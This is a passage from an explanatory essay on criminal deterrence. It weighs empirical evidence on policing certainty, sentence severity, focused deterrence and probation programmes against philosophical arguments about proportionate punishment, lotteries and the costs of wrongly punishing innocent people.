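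These results are for small areas, but a police chief wants to know whether crime falls across the whole city. *More than meets the eye* (2025) uses seven years of data from three large Texas cities, one of which ran a two-year hot-spot programme. When the programme began, violent crime fell across that entire city compared with the other two. Because only one city ran the programme, some other local change could account for part of the drop.

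Hot-spot policing need not mean more arrests. *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, a review of 56 studies, found the largest effects where police addressed the conditions that attracted offenders to a place. Nagin likewise thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops an offence from happening. Arrests per reported crime, the usual measure of *p*, do not count offences prevented in these ways.

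Nagin's conclusion is narrower than the slogan that certainty matters more than severity. The chance that an offence leads to a sanction depends on the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, in that order, and nearly all the evidence is about arrest. That evidence doesn't support mandatory prison terms, which make punishment more certain only after an arrest. Durlauf and Nagin suggest moving money from prisons to police, but call this tentative. Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, think that even advice on how police should deter crime is premature while researchers understand so little about how people form their beliefs about risk.

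### Why severity adds so little

One explanation is compatible with people being rational. People who are arrested can lose their jobs and their friends' good opinion, whatever the court does later. Suppose a shoplifter who gets caught will pay a $1,000 fine and lose a job worth $9,000. Doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected loss, while doubling the fine raises it by only a tenth.

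Another explanation is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose a burglar minds each year in prison 20 percent less than the year before it. A one-year sentence then counts as 1, a ten-year sentence as about 4.5, and a twenty-year sentence as about 4.9. If the government halves the chance of detection and doubles the sentence from ten years to twenty, it cuts the threat nearly in half. A two-year wait for trial weakens the threat by another 36 percent.

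People also respond to the risk they perceive, which often differs greatly from the actual risk, according to a review published by the consultancy NSI (2025). If drivers treat a chance of one in a thousand as zero, a $10,000 parking fine deters none of them. In *When Brute Force Fails*, the policy analyst Mark Kleiman (2005) thought that people commonly ignore such small risks. He described American criminal justice as handing out very severe sentences "almost at random", usually long after the offence, to people who are often impulsive and badly informed.

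The psychology is less settled than Kleiman implies. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) reports Durlauf and Nagin's argument that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events. A driver who mistakes a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined for one in a hundred will treat the $10,000 fine as an expected loss of $100 instead of $10, so severity will deter more than Becker supposed. Misperception can't explain everything, though, because the young men in Hjalmarsson's survey noticed that their risk of jail had risen and showed no clear change in behavior.

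### Swift, certain and mild

If certainty and speed matter most, small sanctions that immediately follow every violation might work well. Hawaii's HOPE programme tried this with people on probation, many of whom used drugs. They took frequent drug tests, and a failed test led immediately to a modest sanction, typically a few days in jail. South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme made drunk drivers take a breath test twice a day and jailed them briefly if they failed. Hahn reports that most participants in both programmes changed their behaviour. He also sees the programmes as a way to identify people who probably need treatment or closer control, because they keep failing even when punishment is certain.

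In a randomized trial that Angela Hawken and Kleiman published in 2009, 21 percent of HOPE probationers were arrested for a new crime within a year, against 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. The federal government then paid for a larger randomized trial, with about 1,500 probationers in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported in 2016 that there was no significant difference in rearrests overall. A trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no benefit.

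These failures are a serious problem for the idea that certainty alone is enough to deter people. The programmes raised the chance of a sanction for a failed drug test almost to 100 percent, which police patrols can never do for burglary. People still reoffended at about the usual rate. Hawaii's results may have depended on local conditions, such as its judges or how lax its ordinary probation had been. Punishment can also provoke defiance, which Braithwaite (2018) argues often outweighs deterrence.

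### Deterring everyone by threatening one person first

Kleiman and the policy researcher Beau Kilmer proposed dynamic concentration, a different way to make punishment certain without paying for more of it. In their abstract, reproduced in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), they describe punishment as "scarce, costly, and painful" and aim to deter with as little of it as possible.

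Suppose A and B each gain 6 from an offence and the sanction is 10. The state sees every offence but can punish only one person per round. If both offend, it tosses a coin. The table shows the average net gain or loss for A and B in each case, and how this changes if the state announces that it will always punish A first.

| Who offends | Coin toss | A always punished first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A +1, B +1 | A −4, B +6 |
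| Only A | A −4, B 0 | A −4, B 0 |
| Only B | A 0, B −4 | A 0, B −4 |
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

If both offend and a coin toss decides who is sanctioned, each expects to lose 5, which is less than the 6 they gain. So each does what they expect the other to do, and the result is either two offences and one sanction every round or full compliance. Either pattern can last indefinitely with the same people, sanction and budget.

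The announcement changes only the top row. A now loses 4 by offending, whatever B does, so A stops. B can work this out, and knows that a lone offender always gets punished, so B stops too, and the state has no one to sanction. The state could have achieved the same result by raising the sanction above 12, as Becker's theory would suggest, or by paying for a second punishment per round, but the announcement costs almost nothing.

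Kleiman gave a similar example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), and noted that it extends to any number of people, since nobody wants to be the first to offend. His 2005 report applies the idea to a car park. A thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and one attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If they all park illegally, each expects to pay $3 in fines, so they keep doing it. If fewer than 300 parked illegally, the expected fine would be more than $10, and they would stop too. The attendant can bring the number below 300 by ticketing every car, starting at the front of the car park and working back. Drivers learn to leave the front spaces empty, and the attendant moves on to the next ones.

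The method works only if A believes the threat and B knows that A believes it. Detection also has to be good already. If the state sees only half of all offences, A expects to lose just 5 even when first in line, and goes on offending. The threat also has to be able to deter A. If A gains 12 from offending, A will offend in every round and use up the only punishment, leaving B free to offend as well. In that case, the state would do better to put B first.

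*Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, by the economists Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, shows that widespread evasion can persist under random enforcement, while a known order of priority can make compliance the only rational choice, at least for people who reason as the theory assumes. The economists also ran a field experiment on 13,432 property taxpayers with a district of Lima. The district sent threats in batches small enough to carry out, and sent more as people paid. The economists estimate that this method would raise about 10 percent more revenue from the same amount of enforcement.

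### Who goes first?

The objective doesn't restrict how the state chooses A. When A and B are alike, either order ends with no offences and no sanctions, so a planner who counts only those has no reason to prefer one. Kleiman remarks that the attendant could just as well start with the lowest licence plate numbers. In principle, the attendant could also start with drivers of one race, or with those who had complained about the council. When people differ, the best order under the objective isn't based on blame. In Lima the district ranked taxpayers by how much it expected to collect for each unit of enforcement capacity. In the two-person case, the planner does best by threatening whoever is easier to deter, who may well be the less dangerous one.

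A defender of the method can reply that A has little to complain about. The state punishes A only for offending, and everyone who offends is liable to punishment under the law. Under the coin toss, somebody suffered a sanction in every round. If the threat works, A and B end up in the same position.

The strength of this reply depends on how well people comply. Suppose A and B each slip in one round out of ten, independently of each other. In 100 rounds the state will punish A about 10 times and B about 9, because B escapes only when both slip in the same round. But if the threat fails and both keep offending, the state punishes A every time and B never, only because A comes first on the list. Choosing the order by public lottery would give them the same chance of being first and deter them just as well. A planner has no reason to hold one unless somebody requires fairness. Kleiman acknowledged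 this, introducing his cost calculation with the words "Putting aside the question of justice".

### Focused deterrence in practice

Police forces apply a related idea to violence. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, in the 1990s, police called gang members to meetings and warned them that if anyone in a gang committed serious violence, the authorities would use every legal means against the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Social service agencies offered members help, and local people, including Black clergy, challenged their excuses for violence. Many American cities have since copied this approach, which criminologists call focused deterrence. Choosing whom to punish first by conduct is easier to defend than choosing by licence plate number, but the threat also covers gang members who had nothing to do with the violence.

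Supporters cite large effects. Hahn credits Ceasefire with a 63 percent fall in youth homicide, and a programme aimed at drug markets in High Point, North Carolina, with a 57 percent fall in violent crime. Nagin is more cautious and says later assessments of High Point found much smaller effects. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, none of which assigned people or places at random. Nineteen reported a notable reduction in crime, but the more rigorous designs found smaller effects. An updated review, *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, covers 50 evaluations, nine of them randomized, and finds an average reduction of 23 percent.

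*Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence* (Brennan, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence up to 2019 did not justify the reputation of focused deterrence. Cities tend to start these programmes after an exceptionally violent year, and violence would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Many of the studies were small, and those with disappointing results were less likely to be published. In a small randomized trial in England's Thames Valley, people in the programme committed 1.24 violent offences each in six months, against 1.73 in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the total harm of the programme group's crimes was significantly lower.

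Brennan and colleagues are running a much larger trial in five English cities. They randomly assigned 2,976 people to focused deterrence or the usual services, enough to detect a 20 percent fall in violent offences. Delivery ended in March 2026, and Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence* gives late 2027 as the date for the final report. The threat was hard to deliver. Only 73 percent of those assigned to the programme received even a first visit. Some support workers left out or played down the warning about punishment because they were trying to win the person's trust. Long court delays also made it hard to promise swift consequences.

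The trial shows how police choose people for such a list in practice. Most sites required at least one violent offence in the past two years. Some programmes in Coventry and Wolverhampton also accepted people whom police had recorded only as suspects, and almost 20 percent of those selected in the two cities had no offence attributed to them. About 80 percent of recorded suspects in England and Wales are never charged or cautioned, sometimes because they are innocent. Across the five cities, Black people's share of those in the trial was about four times their share of the general population, although part of that gap reflects which cities took part.

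## Is it wrong to punish out of proportion if that saves resources?

The weak effect of severity is a practical reason to avoid extreme sanctions, but the moral objections would remain even if drivers responded to a $10,000 parking fine exactly as Becker assumed. Someone who calls the fine disproportionate may mean that the driver deserves a smaller one, that the city is using the driver to frighten other people, that most drivers who park illegally pay nothing, or that the city is overstating how bad the offense is. A policy can avoid one of these objections and still be open to the others.

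### What the driver deserves

Suppose the most anyone deserves to pay for parking illegally is $100. To a negative retributivist, a $10,000 fine is $9,900 too much, however much the city saves on parking attendants. A similar objection applies when a judge lengthens a sentence because a risk assessment predicts further crimes.

How much punishment someone deserves is hard to measure. Some retributivists think punishment cancels the unfair advantage an offender gains over people who obey the law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether anyone could measure that advantage and whether its size would match the seriousness of the crime. Nobody can prove that an offender deserves a fine of $100 and not $80 or $150. This is a serious problem if desert has to fix exact sentences, but it matters less if desert only sets an upper limit, because someone who can't choose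 between $80 and $150 can still be sure that $10,000 is too much.

Defenders of the fine reply that the driver saw the sign and chose to take the risk. The philosopher Carlos Nino developed a theory along these lines, arguing that anyone who voluntarily commits a crime, knowing the legal consequences, tacitly consents to them. Larry Alexander objected that such a theory cannot rule out excessive sentences. If the city made illegal parking a capital offence, the theory would imply that anyone who then parked illegally had consented to die. Many offenders also don't know what the penalty is, so they can't have consented to it. An advertised $10,000 fine is better than a secret one, but a warning isn't enough to justify a penalty, just as a homeowner can't justify shooting trespassers by putting up a sign that threatens to.

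Other philosophers argue that offenders forfeit some of their rights. That might explain why a city may fine a driver at all, but it doesn't settle how much a driver forfeits by parking illegally.

### Using one person to deter another

Immanuel Kant held that people must not treat one another merely as means, and his followers object that a state does this when it punishes one person to frighten others. Kant himself thought the state could consider the benefits of punishment as long as it punished only the guilty. On that reading, the objection doesn't condemn every deterrent fine. It is strongest against the extra $9,900, which the driver's own offence doesn't justify and which the city charges only to frighten other drivers cheaply.

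Some defenders of deterrence compare it to self-defence. A person who fights off an attacker is not using the attacker, and a society that threatens burglars is likewise protecting itself. The comparison may justify some punishment, but self-defence must also be proportionate, so a shopkeeper may not shoot a child to save an apple.

G. W. F. Hegel objected more broadly that a state which relies on threats treats a person like a dog, because a threat appeals to self-interest and gives no moral reason to obey. His objection applies to a $50 fine as much as a $10,000 one. Zachary Hoskins replies that legislators can offer both kinds of reason by declaring in a statute that an act is wrong and adding a threat for people whom the declaration does not persuade.

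### What the size of a sanction conveys

Hoskins's reply works best if the threat bears some relation to the wrong. The philosophers Andrew von Hirsch and Antony Duff see punishment as a way to express the censure a crime deserves, so a court that imposes a harsher sentence condemns the act more strongly. A court cannot express degrees of blame with a maximal fine, because the amount depends only on the offender's wealth. A double parker with $50,000 would pay five times as much as a violent attacker with $10,000.

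Offenders and the public draw conclusions from the sentence as well as from what the judge says about the offence. This is a problem for a proposal an economist might make, in which the judge states how serious the offence was and then imposes whatever sanction deters best. If a judge calls a theft minor and then imposes ten years in prison, the thief has good reason to doubt the description. Duff hopes that punishment can work as a secular penance, whose burden helps offenders face what they did and make amends. But a thief serving ten years for a minor theft is more likely to think about the wrong done by the court.

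This objection is weak for parking tickets because they carry little condemnation. The $10,000 fine might convey nothing false about the driver and still be far more than the driver deserves.

### Is the gamble fair?

Under the severe scheme, the city fines 100 cases of illegal parking and ignores the other 99,900. If the drivers all committed the same wrong, this looks like very unequal treatment. A defender can answer that they all faced the same risk when they parked, so the scheme was fair beforehand, as a lottery is.

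In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis asked whether a lottery could be a just punishment. He wanted to explain why courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with the same malice, but only Dee hits. They seem to deserve the same punishment, yet Dee faces execution and Dum a short prison term.

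Lewis imagines a court that instead makes everyone convicted of trying to kill draw straws, with death for a short straw and freedom for a long one. The odds match the risk to the victim, so an attacker whose shot had an 80 percent chance of killing draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Lewis then alters the scheme in small steps, none of which seems to affect its justice. First, officials hold the draw before the trial. Then they give winners a short prison term, so that the trial matters even when everyone knows the result of the draw. Next, they replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and the attacker loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, they let the original crime serve as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the attacker dies, and if the victim survived, the attacker serves the short prison term. This is how courts already treat Dee and Dum, so Lewis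 concludes that the present practice is just only if drawing straws is just.

Lewis debates the fairness of drawing straws in a dialogue between "Yes" and "No". Yes says that the court treats equally guilty people equally because it gives them the same odds and follows the same rule afterwards. No answers that some die and others walk free. When Yes blames fortune for the difference, No replies that the court handed them over to fortune, and that deliberately adding to unequal luck is worse than failing to correct it. Yes points out that a state also adds to unequal luck when it hires firefighters, who volunteer for the risk, as criminals do. Finally, Yes observes that people accept lotteries as equal treatment when they must hand out a burden that they cannot divide, or can divide only at a significant cost. Lewis thought that Yes was winning but that "truth and justice are still somehow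 on the side of 'No'", and he left the question open.

The defence is weaker for a parking fine than for Lewis's straws, partly because drivers do not face equal odds. A driver's risk depends on where the attendants walk and how good the driver is at spotting them. Lewis suggested that criminals might see escaping punishment as a game of skill. A city could reduce this unfairness by sending attendants to streets at random.

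Fines are also easy to divide. Ten mutineers cannot share one execution, but the city can collect its $1 million through 10,000 tickets of $100. Dividing the burden this way requires paying attendants, so Yes's best argument depends on how much the city saves on their wages. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, each further rise in the fine saves less than the one before. A lottery is therefore hardest to justify when the fine is largest, which is also when the inequality is greatest.

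A fair draw may still impose too much on the loser. When an army executes one mutineer in ten by lot, the soldiers have equal chances, but that cannot justify the executions if mutiny doesn't merit death. The best defense of such penalties is that the risk is itself the punishment. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 costs a driver $10 on average, which is hardly excessive for parking illegally. This defense works for Lewis's straws, because the court convicts everyone who draws and sentences each to the risk. But no official has found the drivers in the 99,900 undetected illegal parkings liable for anything, so it is odd to say that the city has punished anyone except those who must pay $10,000.

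### The people whom severity would spare

If harsher sentences prevent crimes, limiting them means that some people suffer crimes that could have been prevented. Suppose there are 1,000 burglaries a year, the police catch one burglar in ten, and no burglar deserves more than a year in prison. Suppose also that raising the sentence to two years would prevent 50 burglaries. Of the remaining 950, 95 would lead to prison, and each of those sentences would be a year longer than the burglar deserves. That is 1.9 undeserved years in prison for each burglary prevented. Many people would reject this trade-off, but fewer would if each extra year prevented a murder.

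A retributivist can say that a burglar wrongs the household, while the state itself wrongs the prisoner who serves the second year. This answer is unlikely to satisfy the household, which pays taxes for protection. A better reply is that the state can often prevent the same 50 burglaries by hiring more police. The state must then choose between imposing undeserved prison time and spending more money, and the evidence that police deter more than long sentences suggests that it will often face this choice. The argument from victims is strongest for grave crimes that the state has no practical way of detecting more often.

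### The robber who may as well kill

Economists have their own reason to punish lesser crimes less. Suppose robbery and murder both carry a 30-year sentence, and a robber has taken the money from a shop where the shopkeeper has seen the robber's face. If the shopkeeper lives, the police have a 40 percent chance of catching the robber, so the expected sentence is 12 years. If the robber kills the shopkeeper, the chance drops to 20 percent and the expected sentence to 6 years, so a robber who cares only about avoiding prison time will kill the shopkeeper.

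Legislators can change this by reducing the sanction for robbery to less than 15 years, which brings its expected sanction below 6 years. The robber then does better by leaving the shopkeeper alive. This is marginal deterrence, which Stigler also illustrated with the example of a thief who may as well take $5,000 if he will lose a hand for taking $5.

Three-strikes laws provide a rough test, since the third offence may be much less serious than murder. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicide rates across American states, 24 of which adopted such laws between 1993 and 1995. The laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. Marvell and Moody suggest that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. These are large increases to attribute to a few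 criminals, and something else may have changed in the same states. In a working paper on California, Radha Iyengar found that people eligible for a third strike became 9 percentage points more likely to commit violent crimes, because the law made the penalties for violent and less violent offences more alike. This is compatible with the fall in arrests that Helland and Tabarrok found, since people might commit fewer but more serious crimes.

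Marginal deterrence does not always require milder sanctions for lesser crimes. The police could instead put more effort into solving murders. If they caught more than 40 percent of robbers who kill, robbers would no longer gain by killing, and robbery could still carry 30 years. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, Shavell shows that the case for graded sanctions assumes that every offence is equally likely to lead to arrest. If the police can set the effort for each offence separately, the optimal sanction is the same for every offence. The expected sanction still rises with harm, but desert limits the actual sanction that offenders serve when caught.

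*Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) raises another difficulty, that a lighter sanction for robbery makes robbery more attractive to people who would otherwise obey the law. In the paper's model the police have a fixed staff, so when many people offend, each is less likely to be caught, and a crime wave can sustain itself. During a crime wave, a lighter sanction for moderate offences does more good than harm because it draws people away from severe ones. When crime is low, it may mainly tempt people who would not have offended at all, and the maximal sanction for every offence is often best. What a robber deserves does not depend on how many other people are committing robberies.

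Some models support milder sanctions more firmly. *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* considers offenders who can take care to avoid causing further harm, such as a burglar who waits until the family is out. If the authorities want to encourage this care, the best fine for the basic offence is less than the offender's whole wealth, even when that offence is serious.

Even when economics recommends harsher penalties for worse crimes, those penalties need not match what offenders deserve. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) shows that once false convictions and careful trials count as costs, a slightly more harmful crime sometimes calls for a much larger penalty. The scale can also start too high. Legislators could keep 30 years for robbery and restore marginal deterrence by making the punishment for murder worse than prison. Posner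 (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, notes a similar practice in medieval law, which punished poisoners by boiling them in oil. Poisoners were especially hard to catch, so the economic argument favoured punishing them more heavily than other murderers. This reasoning separates the penalties for different crimes but doesn't limit any of them to what the offender deserves.

### Juries that hesitate to convict

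A different economic argument does discourage extreme sanctions. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) questions the assumption that a government can raise *f* without affecting *p*. Jurors are rarely certain of guilt, and the harsher the sanction, the more they fear imposing it on an innocent person. They therefore demand stronger evidence and acquit more guilty people.

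Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, give a simple version of this choice. Let *g* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, *A* the severity of the offence, and *α* the juror's aversion to a mistaken conviction. The juror convicts if

(1 − *g*)*αf* ≤ *gA*

The left side is the expected harm of convicting, and the right side is the expected harm of acquitting. If *αf* is four times *A*, the juror will convict when guilt is at least 80 percent likely. If legislators then make the sanction ten times as severe, the juror needs to be almost 98 percent sure. If the offence is also ten times as serious, the threshold returns to 80 percent. Because such jurors are less willing to convict when the sanction is severe relative to the offence, Andreoni concludes that the best fine rises with the seriousness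 of the offence. A government that ignores this reluctance may even encourage crime. If doubling a sanction cuts the chance of conviction from 60 to 25 percent, the expected sanction falls by a sixth.

The best evidence comes from London's Old Bailey court. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied trials there up to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another during this period, which let them compare offences that had lost it with offences that still carried it. Abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The chance also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both increases lasted.

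Laboratory results conflict on whether larger sanctions make people less willing to punish. Feess and colleagues asked participants to judge whether someone had taken money meant for charity. When the money might have vanished by accident, participants punished less often if the fine was larger, which weakened its deterrent effect. When there was no such doubt, the size of the fine made no significant difference. In the experiment in Baumann and Friehe's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), 504 participants in Bonn responded to the quality of the evidence but not to the size of the sanction. Each of them saw only one size of sanction, whereas Feess and colleagues' participants considered both sizes and may have paid more attention to the difference.

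Modern juries often don't know what sentence a defendant faces, but police and prosecutors do. A summary of research by the US National Institute of Justice reports that arrests, indictments and convictions fell after mandatory sentencing laws took effect, while early dismissals rose. Yet offenders were about as likely to go to prison as before, and those who did stayed longer. In this case, officials' reluctance to apply the laws did not cancel the added severity.

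Andreoni's argument limits severity only where there is doubt. In this model, jurors who are certain of guilt convict however harsh the sanction, so clear video evidence would remove their reason to hesitate. Real jurors may still refuse to convict a plainly guilty person because they think the punishment is unjust. Their refusal limits severity, but it comes from their own sense of proportion, which the economic argument does not explain or justify. The limit would rise if jurors became more vindictive.

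Automated screening raises the same issue. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the planner keeps the penalty below the maximum only to spare honest applicants. In one worked case, larger gains from cheating call for more checks but leave the best penalty unchanged. If the checks never accused anyone wrongly, the planner would have no reason to give cheats less than the maximum penalty.

### No more than necessary

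Parsimony is the principle that a state should punish no more than its purposes require. It follows directly from Bentham's view that punishment is an evil in itself. Stigler reached a similar conclusion about first offenders by considering cost. They may have offended almost by accident and are unlikely to do it again, so punishing them heavily is expensive and unnecessary.

Retributivists can accept parsimony too. If desert only sets an upper limit on punishment, a court may impose less than an offender deserves. Positive retributivists think desert is a reason to punish even when nobody will be deterred, but they also recognize that punishment has material and moral drawbacks, which are good reasons not to pursue everyone who is guilty.

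The principle is harder to apply to fines. Becker's formula counts almost no social loss from a fine, however large. But a $10,000 fine can hurt one driver more than $100 fines hurt a hundred drivers, since the larger fine may take money needed for rent. Anyone who counts that suffering has a reason to prefer smaller fines, even without a view about what offenders deserve. That reason still has to be weighed against the cost of hiring attendants.

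The case for disproportionate punishment is much weaker for long prison terms. If Nagin is right that lengthening them deters very little, the extra years cost a great deal and protect few people, except where they keep someone dangerous in prison. An economist can object to the expense, and a retributivist can object if the sentence already exceeded what the crime deserved, so both can support a shorter sentence even if they disagree about what punishment is for.

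## What happens to innocent people when mistakes are priced by their effect on deterrence?

In the standard economic model of enforcement, mistakes matter because they change the incentive to offend. Fining an innocent person, for example, makes obeying the law less worthwhile. A juror who fears convicting an innocent person, by contrast, is worried about that person.

### How mistakes weaken deterrence

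Polinsky and Shavell use the example of police who stop drivers at random and test their blood for alcohol. The test sometimes reads too low and clears a drunk driver, and sometimes reads too high and condemns a sober one. Let *p* be the chance of being stopped, which is the same for drunk and sober drivers. Let *ε*A be the chance that a stopped drunk driver is mistakenly acquitted, and *ε*C the chance that a stopped sober driver is mistakenly convicted.

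Someone who drives drunk gains *g* and expects to pay *p*(1 − *ε*A)*f* in fines. Someone who stays sober still expects to pay *pε*C*f*, because the test is sometimes wrong. A person therefore drives drunk if

*g* − *p*(1 − *ε*A)*f* > −*pε*C*f*

which simplifies to

*g* > (1 − *ε*A − *ε*C)*pf*

Without mistakes, the right-hand side would be the ordinary expected sanction, *pf*. Mistaken acquittals reduce it by lowering the fine offenders expect to pay, and mistaken convictions reduce it by raising the fine everyone else expects to pay, which leaves people with less to gain from obeying the law. If sober drivers failed the test as often as drunk ones, staying sober would not lower a driver's expected fine, so no fine could deter drunk driving. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with first emphasizing, in 1986, that mistaken convictions have this effect. In the formula, a percentage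 point of either error reduces the right-hand side by the same amount.

A government that cares only about deterrence still has some reason to protect innocent people, because better tests and more careful trials make the law a stronger threat. They may be worth paying for even if nobody minds the injustice. But this reason is only as strong as the effect on deterrence, which can be very small even when many people are involved.

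### Screening 100,000 people

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to screen 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have cheated. The software misses 10 percent of the cheats and falsely flags 1 percent of the honest people, and the agency fines everyone it flags $1,000. It fines 900 cheats and 990 honest people, so most of the people it fines are innocent.

A cheat expects to pay $900 and an honest person expects to pay $10. Cheating therefore costs an extra $890 instead of $1,000, so deterrence is 11 percent weaker than it would be with perfect software. The agency can make up for this by raising the fine by about 12 percent, to $1,124, because 89 percent of $1,124 is $1,000. If its objective is a certain level of deterrence, the higher fine fully meets it. The 990 honest people each pay $124 more than before, but the agency's measure of success doesn't count their losses.

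Becker's social loss is a broader measure, but using it hardly changes the result. The theory treats a fine as a transfer to the treasury, whoever pays it, so the roughly $1.1 million that honest people pay in total adds little to the loss. Some newer models, such as Nurhan and Short's, count harm to innocent people directly.

Since only the sum of the two error rates matters for deterrence, the agency would also have no reason to prefer any of these three programs to the others:

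| Cheats missed | Honest people flagged | Cheats fined | Honest people fined | Loss of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0% | 890 | 0 | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 990 | 9,900 | 11% |

An agency that judged the programs by how many cheats they caught would choose the one in the bottom row.

In the table, one percent of the cheats is 10 people, while one percent of the honest people is 990. Adjusting the software to catch 10 more cheats improves deterrence as long as it adds fewer than 990 false accusations, so the agency would accept almost 99 fines on honest people for each extra cheat it caught. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The agency's ratio is so far from Blackstone's because honest people greatly outnumber cheats, as they do in most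 populations that a government might screen.

### Why the maximal fine survives

If people are risk-neutral, then under this theory a government that sometimes punishes the wrong people has no reason to punish more mildly. Suppose the agency screens only 10,000 people, chosen at random, and multiplies the fine by ten, to $11,236. It now fines 90 cheats and 99 honest people. Cheating is as unattractive as before, and honest people pay the same total, an expected loss of about $11 each, but the agency has saved nine-tenths of the cost of screening. It can keep screening fewer people and raising the fine until the fine takes everything people own.

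Polinsky and Shavell find that the same holds for prison if people are risk-neutral or risk-averse about time served. Raising the sentence and cutting detection leaves the total time that innocent people serve the same or lower. This result has some merit, since 891 fewer honest people in the screening example have to deal with a false accusation. But the other 99 each lose ten times as much, and someone who loses $11,236 can lose their home as a result.

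The answer changes when people are risk-averse, because a larger fine brings in less revenue for the same deterrence, as in Shavell's example. Suppose people dread losing $11,236 14 times as much as losing $1,124, though it is only ten times as much money. The agency can then screen one person in 14 and deter cheating just as well. If each screening costs $5, this saves about $464,000 compared with screening everyone. But the agency now fines only 135 people and collects about $607,000 less, so the larger fine is a bad policy.

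If the software had flagged only the 900 cheats, the lost revenue would have been about $289,000 and the larger fine would have been worth it. It is not worth it because false accusations expose 99,000 honest people to the risk of a fine. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when law-abiding people far outnumber offenders, the best fine can be substantially lower because of this risk to the law-abiding.

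The theory can thus justify restraint for the sake of innocent people, but it treats wrongful punishment as a small risk spread over everyone, equivalent to the same risk from bad weather. It gives no special weight to the fact that the government itself has punished someone for something they did not do.

### Punishing the innocent on purpose and by policy

The standard objection to consequentialism concerns a starker case, in which officials know the person is innocent. In Philippa Foot's version, rioters demand a culprit for a crime and threaten to take bloody revenge on part of the community. The judge can prevent this only by framing an innocent person and having them executed. A consequentialist seems bound to say the judge should do it.

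Jason Lee Byas's *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* gives three reasons why this conclusion seems so perverse. The judge sacrifices one person for the benefit of others. The sacrifice is worthwhile only because the rioters are bloodthirsty, so their threats determine what is right. And the judge uses the law against murder to commit a murder. Kai Nielsen defended consequentialism by arguing that the truth would probably come out, after which nobody would trust verdicts and other mobs would make threats of their own. He also argued that refusing to punish an innocent person whatever the consequences is not obviously right, since refusing might lead to a far greater disaster.

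John Rawls gave a more influential answer in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. A legislator may ask whether having criminal courts does more good than harm, but a judge must ask only whether this defendant broke the law, just as a baseball player who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth because it would be better for everyone. To defend framing innocent people, a consequentialist would have to defend an institution that allowed officials to do it. Rawls imagined one and called it "telishment". Officials would have great power to deceive, and citizens could never tell whether a convict was guilty and would have to wonder whether they were next. Rawls thought it very unlikely that such an institution would do more good than harm.

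The benefits agency is a harder case for this answer than the judge is. It frames nobody and does not know which of the people it flags are honest. It could publish its error rates and apply its rule to everyone alike. Most of what makes telishment so harmful would then be absent, so Rawls's test might well approve a rule that fines 990 honest people a year.

Byas argues that moving the decision from judges to legislators does not remove the original objection. He is criticizing theories in which legislators write laws for their good consequences while judges and juries convict only the guilty. In one of his cases, vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the legislature bans blasphemy, and a ban enforced mostly with fines would satisfy them. Judges who then fine blasphemers are faithfully applying the law, but the legislature has still sacrificed peaceful people to appease a mob.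 Defenders of the theory can reply that giving in would encourage more vigilantes, or that a fine is not so bad compared with murder. Byas points out that Nielsen made the same replies on behalf of the judge, and that they can't excuse the legislature if they don't excuse the judge.

The case closest to the screening example is one Byas discusses from Saul Smilansky. Legislators can lower the standard of evidence to deter and lock up more criminals, knowing that courts will also convict more innocent people. Smilansky thought utilitarians would have to lower the standard dramatically if some plausible factual assumptions held. An innocent person may be much more likely to be a victim of crime than to be wrongly convicted, so a lower standard could make innocent people safer overall. This is the best argument for treating false convictions as one harm among others, and Byas thinks even a legislature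 that aimed to minimize rights violations would accept it.

Matthew Altman, who defends the kind of theory Byas criticizes, also holds that nobody may be punished without deserving it. Byas doubts that Altman can rely on this limit, because it requires a way to measure desert before any laws exist, and because a theory with such a limit may be no different from ordinary retributivism. The difficulty of measurement matters less for innocent people, since they clearly deserve no punishment. A more serious problem is that no government could obey the limit literally, because courts that convict anyone will sometimes convict the wrong person. A society with courts must therefore decide how great a risk of this it will accept and how much it will spend to reduce it.

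### How sure should a court be?

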